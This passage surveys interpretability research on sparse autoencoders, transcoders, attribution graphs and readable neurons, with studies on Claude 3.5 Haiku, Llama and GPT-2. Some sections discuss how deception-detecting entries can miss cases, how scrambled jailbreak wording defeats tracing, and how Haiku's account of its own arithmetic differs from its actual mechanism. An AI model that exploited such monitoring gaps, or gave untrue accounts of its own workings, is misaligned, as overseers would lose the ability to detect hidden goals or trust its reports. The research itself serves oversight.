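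An autoencoder may copy activations accurately and still not use the right entries. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. They gave every autoencoder the right number of entries and the right level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. One kind, TopK, recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

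TopK did much better when all the features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. The method can work under favourable conditions, but explained variance doesn't show whether it has. Barez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the method to struggle with large language models. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary methods can recover the true directions if those are close enough to perpendicular, but the directions in these models probably aren't.

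### A different dictionary each time

If the entries were the model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They counted two entries as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them. Smaller dictionaries for a layer in Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they trained nine autoencoders on that Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

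Many of the unshared entries had clear descriptions, so a single dictionary probably leaves out plenty of entries that people would find meaningful. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although longer training increased the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an entry reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Removing entries that almost always reappeared harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many that almost never did. The unstable entries were more often about surface details, such as fragments of words. Individually they differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing up the same information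 in different ways.

Delisle and Tan found a serious exception among the entries researchers are most likely to study. They ranked entries by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero. In five models, including GPT-2, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, important entries were still slightly more reproducible than others, so the two studies don't really conflict. The problem is at the very top of the ranking, where the dominant direction again interferes.

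For example, an autoencoder that has to copy (8, 0) could use the entry (1, 0) at strength 8, or the entries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) at strength 5 each, whose second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as both stay within its limit. Countless other pairs would also work, so different runs can learn different entries. Removing either entry in a pair leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which makes both look important.

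A penalty on activity would favour the single entry, whose total is 8 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that matched between runs rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share to at least 73% in all the affected models and made some of the copies more accurate. But across whole dictionaries the share was only 44–68%, so most of the instability must have a different cause.

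### Entries that split and entries with holes

The size of the dictionary also affects what its entries mean. An entry in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". Both are easy to understand, so the split isn't necessarily a problem, but it means there is no obvious right number of entries.

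A second effect, absorption, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which had its own entry. The "short" entry had absorbed part of the more general concept. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

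The training loss rewards combining features in this way. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate entries would each have to be active at 1, for a total of 2. One entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as exactly at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues proved that combining features this way lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another.

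Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. It matters most when someone wants to use an entry as an alarm. An entry for deception could activate on every example a researcher tries and still fail to activate on some kinds of deception because narrower entries have absorbed them.

### Good scores from random networks

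An entry's readable name doesn't prove that the entry reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same overall scale. In another version, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

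For each autoencoder, they scored the descriptions of 100 entries. The scores for random transformers were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores for the version with random token vectors were near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

A random transformer still receives real text, in which any particular word is rare, and its activations may preserve much of that sparsity. An entry that responds only to the word "bank" would be easy to describe, and an untrained model could produce it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few.

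Korznikov and colleagues put random numbers in the autoencoder rather than in the model. Across several versions, autoencoders restricted in this way scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Their scores were also similar on tests of reading concepts from single entries (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they might seem. In the version that did best overall, the directions were only partly random, because training could move each one as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed above 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the decoder directions were completely frozen, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was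 about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

### Tests against simpler methods

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by whether it helps with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They expected detectors built from dictionary entries to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

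They trained detectors on one set of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). Some of the harmless prompts quoted harmful text but only asked the model to put it in capitals. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

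Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training prompts. Detectors that combined about 20 entries could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the copy had lost some of the relevant information.

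Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and reached a similar conclusion. They say in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that dictionary probes didn't consistently beat simpler ones, even in difficult conditions. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders for steering. Smith and colleagues cited these and other disappointing results, as well as their own, when they decided to put less effort into basic research on the method.

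Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated the autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the dictionary entries, steering with them worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. So the dictionaries contained useful directions that the original procedure had missed. But this method requires knowing the concept in advance, and a researcher who knows the concept could train a probe for it instead.

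Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusions that Smith and colleagues drew from their probing test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors, because a detector that uses only a few understandable concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The test is still good evidence that current dictionaries are a poor choice for this kind of detector, but weaker evidence that their entries are wrong.

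### Finding things nobody was looking for

The strongest case for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to test. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, but researchers can search a dictionary without knowing what they will find. Smith and colleagues found that an entry responding to question marks was among the best at separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect problems like this.

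Marks sees another use when people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his collaborators had a classifier that used a person's gender when it shouldn't have. They looked through the entries it relied on and removed those related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

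Some of the technical problems may be fixable. The changes that Delisle and Tan propose make the most important entries much more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After brief retraining, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal dictionary. Smith and colleagues consider Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow entries together, a promising way to reduce absorption. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both want random controls to become routine, so that a score would count as good only if it beat what a network can get without learning.

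Better training won't necessarily produce a single correct dictionary, though. Marks agreed with another researcher in the same discussion that sparse autoencoders are more like clustering, which sorts data into groups, than a method for finding the model's "true" directions. A business can usefully group its customers by age or by spending, and neither grouping is the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose similarly call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

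An entry named "deception" is therefore a hypothesis about the model. Researchers should test whether the entry is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it, as they would for any other part of a model. Because of absorption, they should also look for cases of deception where the entry does not activate. Passing these tests would support a claim about that entry, but it wouldn't show that the dictionary includes everything the model uses, or how the model gets from one concept to the next. To study how concepts lead to one another, some researchers use transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer rather than reconstruct a single set of activations. Others have returned to studying the model's own neurons.

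## How much of a language model's computation has been traced?

Transcoders let researchers follow a language model's computation from one concept to the next. Before transcoders, researchers traced a few mechanisms by hand, one attention head at a time. Two of these became standard examples, and later work has added to or corrected the first account of each.

### Two circuits traced by hand

The first is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally".

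As in the "Mr Dursley" example, a head in an early layer records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". A later head uses this record to compute a key at "Sally" that matches its query at the last "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and copies it. Without the record, the best match would be the earlier "Aunt", and the later head would copy "Aunt" instead.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are how models use earlier text in general. In the models it studied, these heads formed during a short window of training, just when the models became better at using their context. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and some small models trained on different data went through it in the same way. The researchers also compared predictions from before and after the window on the opening of the first Harry Potter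 book. When a word reappeared with a different continuation, the later model predicted it less well than the earlier one, an error that copying the previous continuation would cause.

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in small two-layer transformers. By the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the second-layer heads were producing the answers. The first-layer heads had contributed directly earlier in training.

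More recent studies have broken the sudden change into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes experiments that freeze chosen activations during training and separate the formation of an induction head into three sub-circuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions. Three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence, and the time this takes grows with the square of the text's length.

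The second circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using several kinds of head:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
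| Induction heads | Second "John" | Match "John" to the record at "went", which also marks it as a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Read the repeat signal and change the name mover heads' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Final "to" | Lower the logit for "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads, which work against the right answer, limit the model's loss when it makes a mistake. If a model gives the wrong name a probability of 99%, its loss is about 4.6, but at 90% the loss is only about 2.3.

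Later work has changed parts of this account. For example, Ahmad and colleagues' measurements suggest that many of the compensating heads oppose the main signal all the time, so the backup heads may not be standby replacements.

The usual summary of the algorithm, "find the names and rule out the repeated one", is also too simple. That rule gives no answer when both names appear twice, but the model still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time when Wang and colleagues tested that case. The heads must be using something more specific than repetition. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that few studies had tested circuits on prompts unlike those used to discover them.

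The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can list its heads from memory, as a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. An AI agent that seems to rediscover the circuit may therefore be remembering it.

### The layer where an answer settles

Tracing heads by hand is slow. A quicker method, the logit lens, shows when an answer appears but not how. It takes the residual stream after any layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

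logits at layer ℓ = U · norm(hℓ)

Here hℓ is the stream vector after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final layer norm, and U is the unembedding matrix. Applying the formula at every layer gives a series of provisional predictions.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens on four models answering multiple-choice questions with four options. At each layer they ranked the letters A to D by logit. They then looked for the layer at which the model's eventual answer rose most sharply in the ranking, and called it the hard decision layer. These are their results on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions:

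| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Each model had the same decision layer on at least three of the four datasets. The exceptions were on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where Llama's layer was 23 and Granite's was 33. Changing the number of options from four to three or five did not change the layer in the two models tested. Labelling the options with Roman numerals made the jump more gradual.

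The idea that a model commits to its answer at one layer fits Qwen much better than Llama. On CommonsenseQA, the average rank of Qwen's eventual answer went from 2.42 just before the decision layer to 1.01 at that layer, so that answer nearly always ranked first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Llama's went only from 2.72 to 1.97, and its accuracy rose another 14 points after that layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models decide earlier, but they tested only one model of each size, each from a different family.

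A model may also settle on an answer before the logit lens can detect it. The study tracked only the answer letters, so it would miss an answer that one layer represented as "second" or "1945" and a later layer converted to "B". The pattern was weaker on open-ended maths problems, although Qwen's top token still tended to settle around layer 25.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

To find out how an answer forms, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the model's MLP layers with something easier to read. An ordinary transcoder takes the same input as one MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using a few active entries from a large dictionary. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

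aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓxℓ)
ŷℓ = D₁,ℓa₁ + D₂,ℓa₂ + … + Dℓ,ℓaℓ

The vector xℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, aℓ lists how active each entry is, and ŷℓ is the copy of the MLP output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the copying error plus a penalty on activity. Ameisen and colleagues call the entries features, though the same doubts about splitting and absorption apply to them as to autoencoder features.

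Swapping in the copies at every layer gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features but nearly twice the copying error (about 22%, against 11.5% for the research model).

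A replacement that is wrong half the time isn't much use for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the replacement missed, and freeze the attention weights and layer-norm scaling at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

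Freezing the attention weights has another purpose. With them fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and tokens:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 also connects to "say Austin", with a weight of 0.4, and an error term contributes −0.2. The input to "say Austin" is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 3. An attribution graph is a diagram of all such contributions for one prompt, from the tokens to the output.

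Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

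### Three answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have reached "Austin" by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

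In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", but the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give something other than a capital. The most convincing test replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that aren't US states also worked but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

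The second case was a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model picks one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", and suppressing them changed how the line led up to its last word.

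Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

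The third prompt, 36+59, is the simplest, and researchers understand it best because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model runs several calculations in parallel. One adds rough sizes, about 36 and about 60, to get a total near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" makes totals ending in 5 more likely. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

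The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network of this kind needs such a step. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

Suppose a feature adds one score for the first number to another for the second, and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four scores. Neither of them sums to 5. So no single step of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in general, but a second step can do so by combining several narrower detectors.

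When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. The attribution graph for that conversation showed the same parallel calculations as before and no sign of carrying. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process.

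The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the correct tens digit and the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The same table feature appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing the feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism in different settings.

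Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found signs of the clock algorithm in language models, with numbers represented by their size and by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues regard these findings as compatible with their own. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features using only ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as those involved in refusing a request, are probably less reliable.

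### How well the graphs predict the model

These tests show that the highlighted features matter, but the tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

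More systematic checks gave mixed results. The strength of one feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The corrected replacement model and the original model responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Cross-layer transcoders may also leave out intermediate steps. For a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, a graph made with ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the longer one. Training may favour such shortcuts, since a feature that writes directly to several layers can require less total activity than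 a chain of features.

A mechanism that researchers already understand makes a better test of circuit tracing. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after a starting year and suppress earlier ones. In 2025, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied circuit tracing to the same model, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model matched the next token 59% of the time.

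The account based on features was messier than the one based on neurons. Some of the most influential features promoted later years, but the top one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A feature ranked 14th out of 137 did nearly the opposite of the task and favoured small numbers, and others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

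The replication is not a clear failure. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and it measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation. Goodfire also found relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments. Other groups can now repeat this kind of test with free software that, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

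### Searching ten million prompts

All these studies began with a behaviour that a researcher had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked first for groups of neurons that often work together, then investigated what those groups do. They used the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B directly, without a transcoder.

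For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next token:

influence = |activation × rate at which the token's log probability changes with the activation|

They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked those that appeared together more often than chance. They then used a network-clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups of up to 128. As a check, the influence score picked out 61–93% of the neurons that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had tied to arithmetic in the same model. Those 28 neurons, all in one layer, carry out base-10 addition in plain sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months.

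One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Removing the six neurons changes its top prediction to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested this group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. When they removed the six neurons, the median was 4.99. When they instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so in the same layers, the median was 0.053. On most of these prompts, almost all the MLP computation in those six layers was unnecessary for producing nearly the same next-token probabilities.

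The six neurons largely duplicate one another. On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, removing any one of them made almost no difference, and a single neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the group's effect alone. Shilov and colleagues compare this to voting. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

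They then counted how many of the roughly ten million new prompts the groups could help explain. A prompt counted if some group was necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. This was true of 10.3% of prompts, compared with about 3% for groups made by shuffling the neurons. The figure fell to 8.7% when the same group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to account for twelve.

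Most of these groups do simple things. Among those that the researchers classified with the help of a language model, 42% complete common phrases such as "each other" and 20% mostly suppress a particular word. Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic and recalling facts, made up 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of the prompts they explained. The search looked only at the last token of each prompt, so it would miss a mechanism in which neurons at earlier positions prepare information. A behaviour without a known group may still have one that the search failed to find. (Other researchers build whole circuits from neurons, which depends on how readable individual neurons are.)

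### What the traced cases leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their figure can't be compared with Shilov and colleagues' 10.3%, because theirs is a judgment about chosen prompts, while the 10.3% comes from an automated test that a single layer can pass. Neither figure measures the share of the model's computation that researchers understand.

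The most important gap comes from freezing attention. An attribution graph for Haiku on the sentence about Aunt Sally shows that the model answered "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It doesn't show why attention went to that word, which is what the induction circuit explained. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this and that theirs is a step backwards in this respect.

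Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features that respond to text after "(b)", but it didn't show how the model selected 1945. The researchers manually found three features that respond to correct options and affect the answer, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. The logit lens can suggest the layer where the model settles on an option, but researchers still can't trace how it makes the choice.

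Attention depends on matches between queries and keys, so to explain it researchers have to consider pairs of features. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, which gives roughly 55,000 pairs for any two positions. A match may also involve several heads at once.

Inactive features can matter too, but the graphs omit them by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, such as a familiar name like Michael Jordan. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, a researcher needs to know why those features were off. Comparing the prompt with one about a made-up person, "Michael Batkin", revealed these features, but this method requires the researcher to guess in advance which prompts to compare.

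On unusual text, error terms can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters, which it refused. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This seriously limits checks for hidden goals, since attempts to get around safety training often use strange wording. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

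## Are a language model's own neurons readable after all?

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because a language model's own neurons looked unreadable. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that same year, GPT-4 explained only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons well.

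Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed his mind. In October 2026 he argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that researchers can therefore study a network directly without untangling it first. Some readers called his essay a major moment in the history of science, while others thought it was badly oversold.

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that researchers can trace a behaviour through a manageable number of neurons, that they can describe what each neuron does, and that they can use those descriptions to predict what the model will decide. There is good evidence that tracing works on simple tasks, and fairly good evidence for the descriptions, at least for a neuron's strong activations. There is very little evidence that anyone can use the descriptions to predict decisions.

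### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations.

Suppose only one neuron in a layer is active, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, −1, 0.3, 0.8). The layer's output is then (1, −2, 0.6, 1.6). To preserve this neuron's effect, a circuit built from output entries has to include all four entries, while a circuit built from neurons has to include only the one neuron.

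Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of output entries on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The score is the logit for the right verb minus the logit for the wrong one. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this score over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most influential, replaced the rest with their average activations, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than the output-entry circuits.

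A better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. This method, called RelP, treats every non-linear step as if it were linear by holding quantities such as the attention weights at the values they had on that sentence. It then calculates

influence = (activation − activation on the contrasting sentence) × rate at which the score changes with the activation

If a neuron's activation is 3 after "managers" and 1 after "manager", and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the neuron's influence is 0.4.

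With this ranking, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's score, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits made of dictionary entries were no smaller. Neurons were still the better choice when Arora and colleagues left out the contrasting sentences, which matters because most real text doesn't come in matched pairs. Because neurons are the model's own parts, using them also avoids having to train a dictionary and account for its copying error.

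However, these tests replaced only neurons. The attention heads kept running, so the circuits don't explain what attention contributed. The circuits also needed far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the score. That is too many for anyone to make sense of by looking at them, whereas a person could read through 200 neurons in an afternoon.

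They also repeated an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had used a transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Changing any of the six groups except the one for the concept of a state changed the model's top answer.

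Two different models and two different methods led to the same intermediate steps, so those steps are probably real. But the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, then chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense, and their explanation leaves out the remaining 234. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

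### What the 90% figure counts

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the audits count a SwiGLU neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable, because the model adds the neuron's output vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, but it makes the figure easy to misread. A neuron that responded to boats when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those have two jobs in total. The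 2023 projects scored whole neurons, in older models and by different rules, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, but more weakly to other sea voyages and steam engines. A Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Whether each neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata reports that about 97% of the neurons in the small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He would have preferred not to give an overall score, but early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without one.

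Ignoring weak activations is justified only if the model works nearly as well without them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. This result is the main evidence that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations. They find this influence in activations above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

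The 2.9% increase in loss looks larger when converted to training compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the rough rate used earlier to judge sparse autoencoders, a model with 2.9% more loss is about as good as one trained with 56% of the original compute. Each weak activation contributes little, but together they seem to improve the model as much as a large share of its training compute does.

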